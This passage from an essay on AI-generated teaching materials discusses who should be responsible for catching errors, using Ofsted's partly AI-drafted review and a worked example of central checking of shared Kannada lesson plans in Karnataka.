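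Teachers' lack of subject knowledge is harder to fix than their lack of time. A rule that makes teachers responsible for accuracy does not help them check material outside their specialism. AI training would not teach them the subject either, though it might make them suspicious enough to ask a colleague.

Ofsted's errors about the AI Act, which appear in its report's review of research and policy, got past several readers. Ofsted used AI to produce a structure and early first draft of the literature review, researchers rewrote and edited the draft, and outside experts reviewed the final report. Ofsted does not say which passages came from the AI draft, and people make such mistakes without AI. But the readers who missed these errors had more time than a teacher usually has when preparing a lesson.

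Central checking, as in Karnataka, can catch some errors before they reach teachers. Suppose that one of the Kannada plans there, which teachers copied 57 times on average, contains a wrong word, and that each teacher has an 80 per cent chance of noticing. If nobody checks the plan centrally, the number of classes that receive the wrong word is, on average,

57 × 0.2 = 11.4.

If a curator with a 95 per cent chance of noticing checks the plan first, and the teachers then check it as before, the average is

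57 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.6.

These detection rates are invented, and the second result is optimistic because an error that a curator misses is probably harder than usual for teachers to spot. The difference in labour is more certain. If checking for translation errors takes ten minutes, 57 teachers spend nine and a half hours on it in total, while a curator could spend an hour and still save most of that time.

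Central checking works only if teachers use shared plans, because no curator can see in advance a new lesson that a teacher generates. A ministry or school group could still reduce the work left to teachers by providing a tool that retrieves the current curriculum and approved examples. ERO's proposal to explore state-provided tools and the software New South Wales has already built are steps towards this.

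The teacher would still have to check that the lesson suits the class, because nobody else can. It is reasonable to hold teachers responsible for this if the school gives them time to do it. Holding a newly qualified teacher responsible for a subtle error in a state-approved tool's account of the national curriculum is much less reasonable, but guidance that makes "the teacher" responsible for accuracy in general treats both cases the same way.
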